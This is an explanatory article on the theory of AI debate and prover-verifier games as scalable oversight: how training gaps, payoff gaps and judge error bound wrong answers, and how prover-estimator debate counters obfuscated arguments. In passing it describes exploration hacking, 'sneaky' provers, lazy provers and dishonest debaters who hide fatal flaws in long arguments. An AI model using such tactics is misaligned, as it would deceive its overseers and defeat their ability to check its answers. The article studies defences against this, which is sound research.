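# How judge accuracy and imperfect training limit dishonest answers: the bounds in debate and prover-verifier theory

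## What do these bounds measure?

AI safety via debate is a method for training AI systems on questions whose answers human supervisors cannot check alone. Two systems argue about an answer, a human judge decides which one won, and the decision sets each system's training reward. A prover-verifier game has the same purpose, but in it a powerful system, the prover, tries to convince a weaker but trusted system, the verifier. Both methods address scalable oversight, the problem of giving AI systems accurate feedback on work too complex for people to judge directly.

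Researchers have proved theorems about which answers debate and prover-verifier games reward. The simplest assume perfect players and a judge who never errs. Real training falls short of perfect play and real judges make mistakes, so the more useful theorems allow for both and put an upper limit on the share of questions that the trained system still answers wrongly. This limit is a bound on dishonesty in a narrow sense of the word.

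### Judging a debate instead of an answer

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent doing a social science research project. The agent might compute hundreds of subgroup statistics and report the most surprising one. An expert who reads only the finished paper has little chance of noticing this.

When an answer's flaws are too subtle for a human expert to find, a second AI system might notice them and could tell the expert where to look. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a debate game based on this idea in *AI safety via debate*. Since a criticism can also have flaws, the system that gave the answer can reply, and the exchange continues until it reaches a statement that the human can judge. They compare this to the board game Go, where a novice cannot tell whether a champion's move is good but can watch two strong players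 finish the game from there and count the score.

In one of their mathematical examples, Alice, one of the debaters, states how many prime numbers there are below 2²⁰, about a million. The judge can add and can test one number for primality, but cannot check the total by hand. Alice must also state how many primes are in the lower half of the range, which fixes the number in the upper half. If the total is false, the count for at least one half is also false. Bob, her opponent, picks a half with a false count, and Alice has to split it again. After twenty splits, the range is a single number about which Alice has made a false claim, and the judge tests that number.

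All of this depends on Bob picking a false half every time. Irving and colleagues claimed, as a general hope, that lying is harder than refuting a lie in the debate game, and they treated whether this holds in any given setting as an empirical question. If Bob has limited computing power, he may know that the total is wrong but be unable to find the false half, a difficulty that led to the later prover-estimator protocol. For every problem that debate can efficiently decide, though, the judge needs to inspect only a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of the input's size, as Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) proved in *Debate is efficient with your time*.

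### One question, from draw to reward

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example closer to everyday work. A coding system, debater A, has produced a pull request, which is a set of proposed changes to a program. The pull request is so long that an engineer could not carefully review every one like it during training. A reviewing system, debater B, looks for faults.

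The mathematics requires the dispute to be a yes-or-no question, such as "does this change meet its specification?" A distribution μ describes how often each kind of question comes up in training. The training program draws a question x from μ, and A commits to an answer, A(x), which is 1 for yes or 0 for no. The correct answer is L(x).

B claims that a particular function returns a wrong value on a certain input. A defends the code by tracing the function step by step on that input. B responds that the library called in one of those steps does not behave as A described. A cites the library's documentation. B replies that the production system runs a different version from the documented one. A human can now settle the matter by checking which version is installed, without understanding the pull request. A leaf question is a small question like this, at the end of a debate that has gradually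 narrowed.

The rules of the debate turn the judge's answer into a number V between −1 and 1. A receives V and B receives −V. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts both systems to make higher-scoring play more likely, and the program draws the next question. People don't need to judge every debate. Irving and colleagues suggested training another model to predict the human verdicts, and comparing its predictions with real judges' verdicts on the same debates.

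The human judge takes no part after training. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, would still run the debate when someone uses the system, and would trust A's output as long as B does not point out a flaw. Irving and colleagues thought the debate could stop once the agents have stated their answers, so the bounds on dishonesty concern A's opening answer. If the judge picks the wrong winner in one debate, the only harm is that the reward trains A incorrectly.

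### Provers and verifiers

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) removes the opponent and trains the judge, called the verifier. The game rewards the verifier for deciding correctly and the prover for getting the verifier to output yes, whatever the correct answer is. One task asks whether an image contains a blue plus sign. If it does, the prover's best strategy is to send the coordinates of the plus, which the verifier then checks. If it does not, the prover sends the coordinates of the most plus-like patch, and a well-trained verifier checks that patch and outputs no.

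In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) had language models play a version of the game on grade-school mathematics problems. They prompted one model, the prover, to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". It earned reward for convincing solutions that were correct in the helpful role and wrong in the sneaky role. A smaller model, the verifier, scored how convincing each solution was. Under the formal reward rule, a solution that fits the assigned role always earns more than one that does not, and among solutions that fit, a higher verifier score earns more. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones using labelled examples, which included sneaky solutions from earlier rounds.

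Code review fits this format too. In the running example of *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024), a weak but trusted verifier questions a powerful prover to decide whether a piece of code meets its specification.

### Completeness and soundness

Two guarantees describe a game that works as intended. Completeness guarantees an honest player at least a stated degree of success. Soundness holds a dishonest player to at most a stated degree of success. In the doubly-efficient paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues express both as probabilities that the verifier accepts, which they write V = 1. If the correct answer is yes and A plays honestly, then

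$$\Pr[V=1] \ge c \quad \text{for every opponent } B'.$$

If the correct answer is no and B plays honestly, then

$$\Pr[V=1] \le s \quad \text{for every opponent } A'.$$

They require c to be above one half and s below it. Any such gap is enough, because the judge can widen it by repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict. For instance, with c = 0.9 and s = 0.2, the majority verdict of three debates accepts a true claim with probability at least 0.972 and a false one with probability at most 0.104, if errors in the three verdicts are independent. More repetitions widen the gap further.

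In a prover-verifier game, the verifier must guard against every prover without an honest opponent's help. Hammond and Adam-Day write the guarantees with two error rates, replacing c with 1 − ε_c and s with ε_s. Other theorems bound expected payoff instead of the probability of acceptance. They set a minimum for an honest player and a maximum for a dishonest one. The prover-estimator theorem is one of these, and its soundness holds only on average over the questions in μ.

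### Equilibrium, exact and approximate

Knowing what an honest player could earn does not settle what a trained system will do. To get from one to the other, theorists assume that training has brought both players close to an equilibrium. Write u_A(A, B) for the average payoff of strategy A against strategy B, over questions drawn from μ. In an approximate equilibrium neither player can gain more than α by changing its own strategy while the other's stays fixed. For A this means

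$$u_A(A,B) \ge u_A(A',B) - \alpha \quad \text{for every alternative } A',$$

and the same condition holds for B with its own payoff. When α is zero this is a Nash equilibrium.

In a Stackelberg equilibrium one player, the leader, commits to a strategy first, and the follower replies as well as it can. The leader has to value each option by the reply that the option would provoke. If B*(A) is the follower's reply to A, the approximate version requires

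$$u_A(A,B^*(A)) \ge u_A(A',B^*(A')) - \alpha \quad \text{for every alternative } A',$$

with each of the follower's replies also within α of the best one available.

Whether the prover sends useful evidence can depend on who moves first. Anil and colleagues point out that when neither player moves first, a verifier that ignores the prover can be part of a Nash equilibrium. The prover gains nothing by sending useful evidence, and the verifier gains nothing by reading useless evidence, so neither benefits from changing strategy alone. If the prover moves first, its best strategy is to send messages that reveal nothing about the answer. If the verifier moves first, it can commit to checking evidence, and the prover's best reply is then to supply evidence that passes the check. Kirchner and colleagues and *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) therefore work with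 equilibria in which the verifier moves first.

In prover-estimator debate, debater A is the leader, so it commits to a strategy before B responds. A never commits in this way during real training, but a training schedule can imitate it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating B several times for each update to A, so that B stays close to its best response to A's current strategy while A learns.

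### Four quantities and one inequality

The α in these formulas is the training gap, the difference in average payoff between the best strategy available to the system and the one it learned. It is hard to measure because nobody knows the best strategy. A flattened reward curve is weak evidence that the gap is small, because a system can stop improving while still far from the best strategy. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, worry in particular about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain high-reward strategies so that training never reinforces them. They know of no robust way yet to rule this out.

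The payoff gap, Δ, is the smallest amount by which the expected payoff of an honest answer exceeds that of a dishonest one. It depends on the rules of the debate and on how well the opponent exploits a wrong answer. Judge error is the rate at which the judge rewards the wrong side. The error is random if the verdict varies between repeated judgments of the same question, and systematic if the judge makes the same mistake every time.

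What the theorems limit is residual dishonesty, the fraction of questions from the training distribution that the trained system answers wrongly:

$$\gamma = \Pr_{x\sim\mu}[A(x)\ne L(x)].$$

Some invented figures may help. Suppose that a coding system has an average payoff of 0.49, and that the best strategy open to it would earn 0.50. The training gap is 0.01. If every wrong answer costs at least 0.2 in expected payoff, that is the payoff gap. If raters who look up the library version repeatedly get it wrong 4 times in 100, judge error on that question is 4%. And if the system gives wrong answers to 300 of every 10,000 questions drawn from μ, γ is 3%. In practice this last figure is the one that nobody can observe, because finding it would take a supervisor who already knew the answers. The theorems approach it from the other three, and their results have the form

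$$\gamma \le F(\alpha,\ \Delta,\ \text{judge error}).$$

The function F rises with the training gap and judge error, and falls with the payoff gap. Individual theorems add their own conditions, for example that an honest system can defend its correct answers. Since α and Δ are both amounts of payoff, neither means much alone. A training gap of 0.01 is small if a wrong answer lowers the payoff by 0.2, but too large to give a useful bound if it lowers the payoff by only 0.001.

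Buhl and colleagues use such an inequality in their sketch of a safety case for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. One step is the bound itself, that near equilibrium the agent makes mistakes in at most a fraction ε′ of cases. Another is an argument that the setting can tolerate that many mistakes, whichever cases they occur in. The second step is necessary because γ is an average-case guarantee, which limits how many answers are wrong but not which ones.

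### Honest means correct

In the proof of the prover-estimator theorem, A is dishonest on a question exactly when A(x) ≠ L(x). Buhl and colleagues also define honesty as outputting correct answers. Neither definition depends on belief or intent. If the coding system overlooks a bug and sincerely reports that its change meets the specification, the report counts as dishonest. The same report counts as honest if it is true, even if the system has detected a security hole that the specification does not cover.

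This definition makes sense because a wrong answer is much easier to define formally than scheming, and a bound on all wrong answers covers the deliberate ones. But it leaves out deception that uses true statements. Buhl and colleagues concede that a debate over whether a research paper contains untrue claims might miss claims that are true but subtly misleading.

"Correct" is also a technical term. Where an answer key exists, as for the mathematics problems that Kirchner and colleagues used, a correct answer is one that matches the key. Debate is meant for questions without a key, and most theorems about it define the correct answer in terms of human judgments. In Li and colleagues' definition, a question is split repeatedly into subquestions, ending in leaf questions. The correct answer to a leaf question is whatever the human judge answers, and an agreed rule combines the answers level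 by level up to the original question. So if every rater looks up the library version on the same outdated page, the number on that page is the correct answer under this definition, and a coding system that reports the version actually installed may count as dishonest.

Random error does less harm to the definition. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, models the human judge as a source of answers that can vary each time. The doubly-efficient paper allows for this variation by defining the correct answer as the one that the full computation, with all its human judgments, would return more than two thirds of the time. A rater who occasionally misreads a page may give a different answer without changing which answer counts as correct, but a mistake that all the raters share becomes part of the correct answer.

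## How does a small training gap limit wrong answers?

The simplest bound of this form is a ratio. If every dishonest answer costs at least Δ in expected payoff, and the system forgoes at most α on average, then

$$\gamma \le \frac{\alpha}{\Delta}.$$

A system whose average payoff is close to the best achievable cannot give many answers that each lose a lot of payoff. In the coding example, the training gap was 0.01 and the payoff gap 0.2, so at most 0.01/0.2 = 5% of the answers can be wrong. The example's invented rate of 3% is within this limit. If each wrong answer lowers the payoff by exactly 0.2, together they lower the average by 0.006. The remaining 0.004 of the training gap must come from some other weakness, such as poor arguments for correct answers.

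### The derivation

Hold the judge and the opponent's strategy fixed. Write v*(x) for the highest expected payoff that A could earn on question x, and v(x) for what the trained system earns. The forgone payoff on that question is g(x) = v*(x) − v(x), and the training gap limits its average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}[g(x)] \le \alpha.$$

Now separate the questions that the system answers dishonestly, a fraction γ of the total, from the rest:

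$$\mathbb{E}[g] = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[g \mid \text{dishonest}] + (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[g \mid \text{honest}].$$

Since g is at least Δ on dishonest questions and at least zero on honest ones, the right-hand side is at least γΔ. So γΔ ≤ α, and dividing by Δ gives the bound γ ≤ α/Δ.

The algebra requires that forgone payoff is never negative and that Δ holds on every question. In practice, training must also be able to find the comparison strategy, the one that earns v*(x). Otherwise, α may stay large however long training continues.

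### What fails without each premise

Forgone payoff cannot be negative when the comparison is with the best possible play on each question. But nobody knows the best play, and a theorist may instead compare the system with a particular honest strategy. The trained system might do better than that strategy on some questions, for instance by defending correct answers more persuasively. Suppose it earns 0.02 more on each of the 90% of questions that it answers correctly, and 0.2 less on each of the other 10%. Its average shortfall is 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.002. Dividing by 0.2 gives a bound of 1%, although 10% of the answers are wrong. If the system can beat the comparison strategy by at most β on any question, the same separation of questions leads to a valid bound:

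$$\gamma \le \frac{\alpha+\beta}{\Delta+\beta}.$$

With β = 0.02, this gives exactly 10%.

Next, suppose that on a fraction η of questions a wrong answer gets the same payoff as a correct one, perhaps because the opponent cannot find the flaw. The system can get all of these wrong without losing any payoff, so the bound becomes γ ≤ η + α/Δ. With η = 5%, α = 0.02 and Δ = 0.2, the bound is 15%, and further training cannot bring it below 5%. It is not enough for wrong answers to lower the payoff on average. If a wrong answer lowers the payoff by 0.4 on half of the questions and by nothing on the other half, the average loss is 0.2, but a system with no training gap can still be wrong half the time. Where the judge makes a systematic error, a wrong answer may even get a higher payoff than a correct one, and better training then leads to more wrong answers.

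A protocol can limit the average payoff of every strategy that is often wrong, instead of guaranteeing a gap on each question. Prover-estimator debate has this kind of soundness. Li and colleagues note that it is enough to make debaters who maximise their win rates honest on all but a small fraction of questions. Their own protocol makes honesty the best policy on each question separately.

The premise about the comparison strategy is the hardest to check. Suppose training cannot produce a coding system that finds and defends the correct answer on difficult programs. The trained system may have no gap relative to the best strategy training can reach, yet still give many wrong answers. Its gap relative to v*(x) also includes the difference between that best strategy and v*(x). If the best reachable strategy earns 0.05 less than v*(x) on average, and the trained system earns another 0.02 less,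 the gap is 0.07. With Δ = 0.2, the bound on wrong answers is 35%, and perfecting the training would reduce it only to 25%.

Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, criticise earlier debate theory on this point. A debater may have a winning strategy exactly when its answer is correct and still be unable to find that strategy. In their model, the debaters do not know how the judge decides and learn this one verdict at a time. In some of their examples, opposing debaters never learn the correct answers, whereas cooperating debaters learn them after a constant number of mistakes. Lechner and colleagues also argue that regret, the shortfall against a comparison strategy, is a more useful objective during learning than the usual one, the number of debates lost. A debater can win with a wrong answer until its opponent learns the objection that would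 defeat it.

The payoff itself offers a way around the unknown best strategy. Suppose that acceptance pays 1 and rejection pays 0, that the judge accepts a dishonest answer with probability at most s, and that the system's average payoff is P. Correct answers earn at most 1, so P ≤ (1 − γ) + γs, and therefore

$$\gamma \le \frac{1-P}{1-s}.$$

With P = 0.97 and s = 0.2, at most 3.75% of the answers are wrong. The calculation needs no estimate of α, but it counts each mistaken rejection of a correct answer as a sign of dishonesty. If the judge errs at random 10% of the time, a perfectly honest system earns 0.9, yet the bound is about 11%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues similarly propose using A's expected payoff to judge whether prover-estimator training has succeeded, meaning that it gives a correct answer with probability at least 1 − 5ε for a chosen tolerance ε.

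### The payoff gap for an unreliable judge

Completeness and soundness give a value for Δ directly. Suppose again that acceptance pays 1 and rejection 0, and that A can choose to defend either answer. An honest answer then earns at least the completeness level c, and a dishonest one at most the soundness level s. The payoff gap is at least

$$\Delta = c-s.$$

A symmetric random error is a special case. If the opponent exposes every wrong answer, but the judge rewards the wrong side with probability δ, then c = 1 − δ and s = δ, so Δ = 1 − 2δ. The raters who misread the library version 4% of the time leave a gap of 0.92. With a training gap of 0.02, less reliable judges give these bounds:

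| Random error rate δ | c | s | Payoff gap Δ | Bound on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 2.5% |
| 40% | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 10% |
| 49% | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 100% |

The last bound is useless because a system that answered every question wrongly would earn only 0.02 less on average (0.49 instead of 0.51). Changing the payoffs to 1 for a win and −1 for a loss would double both Δ and α, leaving their ratio unchanged.

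### A system that reaches the bound

No better bound is possible from α and Δ alone. The judge in the middle row accepts honest answers 60% of the time and dishonest ones 40% of the time. If a system plays perfectly on nine questions out of ten and gives a wrong answer on the tenth, its average payoff is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58, which is 0.02 below the best attainable. With that gap, the bound allows at most 10% wrong answers, so this system reaches it exactly.

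The construction works for any α up to Δ. The system answers wrongly on a fraction α/Δ of questions, losing exactly Δ of payoff on each and none on the rest. It could concentrate its errors on one topic or spread them at random, with the same average payoff. Real systems will usually answer wrongly less often than the bound allows, because they also lose payoff on correct answers or because many of their wrong answers lose more than Δ.

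### Paying a prover for the truth

The idea of limiting wrong answers by rewarding them less is older than AI debate. *Rational Proofs* (Azar and Micali, 2012) replaced the possibly malicious prover of classical proof systems with one who only wants to earn as much as possible. The prover, Merlin, has unlimited computing power and answers questions for Arthur, who has little. Arthur pays Merlin without verifying the answer, using a formula whose expected value is highest when the answer is correct.

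Azar and Micali's main example is counting the solutions of a logical formula, but the same method works for counting the primes below 2²⁰. Merlin reports a total y. Arthur picks one number in the range at random and tests whether it is prime. The report amounts to a forecast that the number will be prime with probability q = y/2²⁰, so Arthur can pay for it with Brier's scoring rule, a formula for rewarding accurate forecasts. In the version that Azar and Micali use, Merlin receives 2q(2 − q) if the number is prime and 2(1 − q²) if it is not. When the true proportion of primes is p, the expected payment works out as

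$$2-2p+2p^2-2(q-p)^2.$$

Only the last term depends on Merlin's report, and it is zero when q = p. An error lowers his payment by 2(q − p)², which is tiny when the error is small. If the maximum payment is 2, reporting a total that is wrong by one lowers his payment by about two trillionths. A prover with a training gap of 0.02 could therefore be wrong by a tenth of the range, about 100,000, on every question. In the debate over the same total, Alice loses her entire reward if she is wrong by one and Bob plays perfectly.

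In *How to Make Rational Arguments Practical and Extractable*, Campanelli, Ganesh and Gennaro work out a similar case in which the prover must count the 1s in a string of n bits, and the smallest loss from a wrong count is 2/n². They also state the main step of the inequality for a single question, which is that a prover that errs with probability ε loses at least εΔ. Averaging both sides over the questions in μ gives γΔ ≤ α.

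In *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers*, Chen, McCauley and Singh (2015) define a protocol as having a utility gap of u if provers who mislead the verifier lose more than 1/u. In the notation used here, Δ = 1/u, so the bound is γ ≤ uα, and a larger u gives a weaker guarantee. Azar and Micali had earlier sought a stronger property, that every departure from the best strategy cause a significant loss, but their own protocol did not achieve it. Chen and colleagues require a loss only when the final answer is wrong, which is enough to derive γ ≤ α/Δ.

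One protocol turns an ordinary interactive proof into a payment scheme. A classical prover can prove only that the answer is yes, so the scheme needs a way to reward a truthful no. Provers who answer no receive 1/2. Provers who answer yes must prove it, and they receive 1 if the verifier accepts and 0 otherwise. The verifier accepts a good proof of a true claim with probability c = 1, and accepts a false claim with probability at most s = 1/3. Compared with answering truthfully, a false no therefore loses 1 − 1/2 = 1/2, and a false yes loses at least 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 on average. The payoff gap is the smaller of these losses, 1/6, even though c − s is 2/3. Paying 2/3 for a no would make both losses 1/3, which doubles the gap to half of c − s, the most any fixed payment allows.

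In other cases Δ is larger than c − s. Suppose an honest answer earns 0.9 and a dishonest one 0.7 on one question, and 0.5 and 0.3 on another. The gap is 0.2 on both questions, but across the two c is only 0.5 and s is 0.7, so c − s is −0.2. Chen, McCauley and Singh (2018), in *Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees*, therefore require expected payments on all true claims to be clearly separated from those on all false ones before they convert a payment scheme into a classical proof. The bound on γ does not need this condition, because it compares honest and dishonest answers to the same question.

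### Lazy provers and small gaps

Merlin responds to a difference of two trillionths because Azar and Micali assume that he pursues any gain, however small. Chen and colleagues warned in 2015 that a real prover might get lazy and return a default answer without computing anything. Suppose that the correct answer is yes on 70% of questions. A prover that always says yes is wrong on the other 30%. If each error reduces its reward by Δ, it loses 0.3Δ per question on average. If working out the answer costs more than that, the prover does better by always saying yes.

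Reinforcement learning has a similar difficulty with small differences. If payoffs have a standard deviation of about 1 per debate, the average over N debates has a standard error of about 1/√N, so detecting a difference of Δ takes at least roughly 1/Δ² debates. That is 25 debates for Δ = 0.2, and 250 billion for counting the 1s among 1,000 bits, where Δ is two millionths.

Chen and colleagues classify protocols by how quickly the loss shrinks as the input length n grows. With a constant gap, a wrong answer costs at least some fixed amount. With a polynomial gap, the loss is at least 1/nᵏ for a fixed k. With a negligible gap it may shrink exponentially. The following table works out how small the training gap must be to guarantee at most 10% wrong answers, using one example of each kind:

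| Loss from a wrong answer | Required α, n = 10 | Required α, n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant: 1/6 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| Polynomial: 1/n² | 0.001 | 10⁻⁷ |
| Negligible: 1/2ⁿ | 0.0001 | 10⁻³⁰² |

A thousand bits is only about 125 characters of text, so a negligible gap gives no practical protection.

Polynomial gaps can arise when an answer depends on many smaller ones. In one protocol from the 2018 paper, the prover answers m subquestions, and the verifier pays the average of the rewards for them. To reach a false conclusion, the prover may need to lie about only one subquestion, which lowers its payment by 1/m of the usual penalty. If that penalty is 1/6 and there are 100 subquestions, Δ is 1/600. The gap can shrink in the same way in debates that divide a claim into many subclaims.

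Larger payments would not improve the bound, because multiplying every payment by ten also multiplies α by ten. They might persuade a lazy contractor to do the work if the contractor's costs stayed the same. Theorists therefore usually fix the total budget. In *Fiat-Shamir Goes Rational*, Campanelli and Datta instead measure a cheating prover's loss as a share of the honest prover's reward, so the unit of payment doesn't matter.

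### A second provider who checks the first

In *Non-Cooperative Rational Interactive Proofs*, by Chen, McCauley and Singh, Arthur hires a second provider, Megan, to cross-check Merlin. The payments should lead her to agree when he is right and contradict him when he is wrong. Unlike debaters, Merlin and Megan are not pure opponents, because both can earn well from a correct answer.

In one protocol, a provider submits a final answer together with answers to m subquestions. The verifier checks that the final answer follows from the subanswers, then picks one subquestion at random and puts it to two more providers. The first provider earns 1 if their answer matches its own and 0 otherwise. A single false subanswer lowers the first provider's expected payment by 1/m, as long as the other two answer correctly.

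The checkers receive identical payments. Each gets 1/2 for answering no. For answering yes, each gets 1 if they can prove it and −1 if they fail. Chen and colleagues give the loss from a wrong answer as at least 5/6. This is right for a false yes, which earns at most −1/3 on average instead of 1/2. But a false no earns 1/2 instead of 1, so the smallest loss is 1/2, which is still a constant gap.

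With several independent providers, it is less obvious who should bear the loss. A fall in the total payment may not deter the provider who caused the error. Chen and colleagues require that whenever the final answer is wrong, some provider in some part of the game has departed from the intended strategy and would have earned at least 1/u more if everyone in that part had followed it. A training gap measures what one player could gain by changing alone, so a small gap does not automatically limit wrong answers under this definition. For example, two checkers with identical payments could both be playing badly, with neither able to gain unless the other also changed.

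A stronger assumption restores the bound. Suppose that whenever Merlin is wrong, one of two things happens. Either Megan contradicts him, and he alone could have earned Δ more by answering correctly, or she stays silent, and she alone could have earned Δ more by speaking up. If their training gaps are α₁ and α₂, wrong answers that she contradicts make up at most α₁/Δ of all questions, and wrong answers that she lets pass at most α₂/Δ. Adding these gives

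$$\gamma \le \frac{\alpha_1+\alpha_2}{\Delta}.$$

If both training gaps are 0.02 and Δ is 0.2, the bound is 20%, twice what it would be if Megan never missed an error.

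## What does the prover-estimator theorem guarantee?

Prover-estimator debate is a protocol for questions whose answers rest on arguments too long for anyone to check in full. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that a system trained close to equilibrium in this game gives wrong answers to less than a fraction 5ε of questions, where ε is a tolerance the trainers choose. The reasoning resembles that behind α/Δ, but here the payoff gap shrinks with every round of debate, and the theorem's conditions become stricter as the gap shrinks.

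### Flaws that neither debater can find

In the debate about the number of primes, Bob wins because he can find a false half at every step. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate on physics questions with human debaters and judges, and found that a dishonest debater could often take this advantage away by building a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. They call this the obfuscated argument problem.

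The standard example uses the product of two very large random primes. A computer can quickly confirm that the product is not prime, using a test that does not reveal the factors. Finding the factors is so hard that RSA encryption relies on that difficulty. Suppose debater A claims that the number is prime, divides all the possible factors into ranges, and claims that no range contains one. Debater B has run the test and knows that at least one of these claims is false, but cannot tell which, because reliably picking the right range would let B factor the number. So B picks a range more or less at random, A divides it again, and they repeat this until the debate ends, almost always at a small claim that is true.

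*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) gives the everyday example of a pull request that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The function probably has many bugs, but a reviewer may not be able to find them, and its author may not know where they are either.

An honest debater can end up in a position that looks much the same to the judge, defending a long argument in which every step matters while its opponent insists that there must be a mistake somewhere. Every step the judge checks is correct if the argument is honest, and almost every step is correct if it is obfuscated. Barnes and Christiano did not expect the example with primes to defeat debate in practice, because a judge could learn that a search for factors is harder to check than a proof that the primality test works. The physics debates worried them more, since they could construct an obfuscated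 argument for every question they studied.

In their recipe, the dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if its answer is correct and about 50% likely to be true if its answer is wrong. It argues that the subclaim holds and supports the answer, then defends the subclaim in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost any conclusion.

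### A debate about probabilities

In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' solution, B, the estimator, only has to state how likely each subclaim is to be true, rather than find the flaw. A, the prover, has to show where those estimates are wrong.

The debate opens with A's answer to the question. B states a probability that the correct answer is yes, and the training program draws a yes or a no with that probability. If the draw matches A's answer, A receives a small reward. Each round then has five steps:

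1. The prover splits the current claim into q subclaims. A rule agreed in advance, such as a majority vote, determines whether the claim is true once the subclaims have answers.
2. The estimator assigns probabilities to the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
3. The prover bets on the estimator's earlier probability for the current claim, p. It can bet that p was too low (+1) or too high (−1), or make no bet (0).
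4. The program draws an answer to every subclaim from the estimator's probabilities and applies the rule. The result, M, is 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if it comes out false. The prover receives the bet times (M − p), multiplied by the stake for that round.
5. The prover picks one subclaim, which becomes the claim for the next round.

After d rounds, only a leaf question remains. The human judge answers it, and this answer replaces M in a last bet. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

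The stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, the opening reward is 1/4,096. The stakes for the five rounds are 1/1,024, 1/256, 1/64, 1/16 and 1/4, and the stake for the leaf question is 1.

In the example with primes, suppose A divides the possible factors into ten ranges, and exactly one range contains a factor. B gives a probability of 0 that the number is prime. For each range, B gives a probability of 90% that it contains no factor, and adds that exactly one of these ten claims is false. Every draw then contains one false claim, so M is always 0, which matches B's opening estimate, and A earns nothing from the first bet.

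A must now pick a range. Suppose the judge can check it directly. If A bets that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, which averages to zero. To do better, A would have to know where the factor is. B avoids losing, even though it hasn't found the flaw, by being honest about its uncertainty.

### Stability

The protocol gives an honest prover a high reward only if its arguments can tolerate small errors. Suppose a debate counts a drug as effective if more than half of twelve studies are both sound and favourable, and eight are. The conclusion would change only if at least two of those eight turned out to be unsound or unfavourable.

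An estimator can deny that the drug works, while staying as close as possible to the truth about each study, by claiming that two of the eight studies are unsound and that every pair is equally likely to be the unsound one. Each study then has a 75% chance of being sound instead of 100%, while the probability that the drug works falls from 100% to 0. An error of 25 percentage points about each study produces an error four times as large about the drug.

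Stability, ρ, is the largest factor by which errors can grow in this way. Let z* be the correct answers to the subclaims and pᵢ the estimator's probability that subclaim i is true. A decomposition has stability ρ if every set of estimates satisfies

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[M(z)]-M(z^*)\,\big| \;\le\; \rho\,\max_i |p_i-z_i^*|.$$

A smaller ρ means a more robust argument. If all twelve studies are sound and favourable, six would have to be wrong to overturn the conclusion, and ρ is 2. If only seven are sound and favourable, one mistake would overturn it, and ρ is 7. If the rule requires all twelve, ρ is 12.

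Li and colleagues also arrive at 4, for a majority vote over many published papers, two thirds of which support a claim. They show that ρ equals fractional block sensitivity, a quantity from the theory of computation, and they base a different debate protocol on that quantity. They consider it natural to limit ρ, because people should distrust an argument that relies on fuzzy human judgment at each step but collapses if one piece of evidence fails.

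### What an honest prover earns

Two premises protect the honest prover. Provability means that A is able to answer the original question and every subquestion in its decomposition correctly. Stability means that errors grow by at most a factor ρ at each step of that decomposition. If both hold, Theorem 6.1 guarantees an honest prover an expected payoff of at least

$$\frac{1}{\rho^{\,d+1}}$$

against any estimator, however powerful.

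The drug example shows why the stakes have to grow. Suppose the estimator gives only a 20% probability that the drug works, an error of 80 points, and the prover bets that this is too low. If the estimator then tells the truth about the studies, every draw shows that the drug works, and the prover wins its bet at once. To stay consistent with 20%, the estimator has to make the claim fail in 80% of draws. Each failure requires at least two of the eight studies to be wrong, so the errors for the eight studies must average at least 20 points. The prover picks the study with the largest error, which is at least a quarter of the original error. Because the next stake is four times as high, the estimator has only postponed its loss, not reduced it.

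The general case works the same way. Let eₖ be the size of the estimator's error about the current claim when k rounds remain, so that e_d is its error about the original question and e₀ its error about the leaf question. The honest prover always bets in the direction of the error and picks the subclaim with the largest error. If M were always correct, the bet would earn eₖ times the stake, 1/ρᵏ. But M comes from the estimator's own probabilities for the subclaims, and stability limits the resulting distortion to ρeₖ₋₁. The expected reward for the round is therefore at least

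$$\frac{e_k-\rho\,e_{k-1}}{\rho^k}=\frac{e_k}{\rho^k}-\frac{e_{k-1}}{\rho^{k-1}}.$$

When these rewards are added over all d rounds, the intermediate terms cancel and leave e_d/ρᵈ − e₀. The bet on the leaf question earns e₀, provided that the judge answers correctly, and this cancels the last negative term. The opening draw matches the prover's correct answer with probability 1 − e_d. Altogether the prover earns at least

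$$\frac{1-e_d}{\rho^{d+1}}+\frac{e_d}{\rho^d}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\rho^{d+1}}.$$

The prover receives exactly this minimum when the estimator always tells the truth. The estimator cannot lower the prover's payoff by lying, because ρ is at least 1.

### What a dishonest prover earns

The other half of Theorem 6.1 is the soundness guarantee. For every strategy A, there is an estimator B that limits the prover's average payoff to

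$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}\big[V^{A,B}(x)\big]\;\le\;\frac{\Pr[A(x)=L(x)]}{\rho^{\,d+1}}+\eta.$$

Here η is a small allowance for the estimator's imperfections. This half doesn't require stability or provability, so it holds even if the prover deliberately chooses fragile decompositions full of questions nobody can answer.

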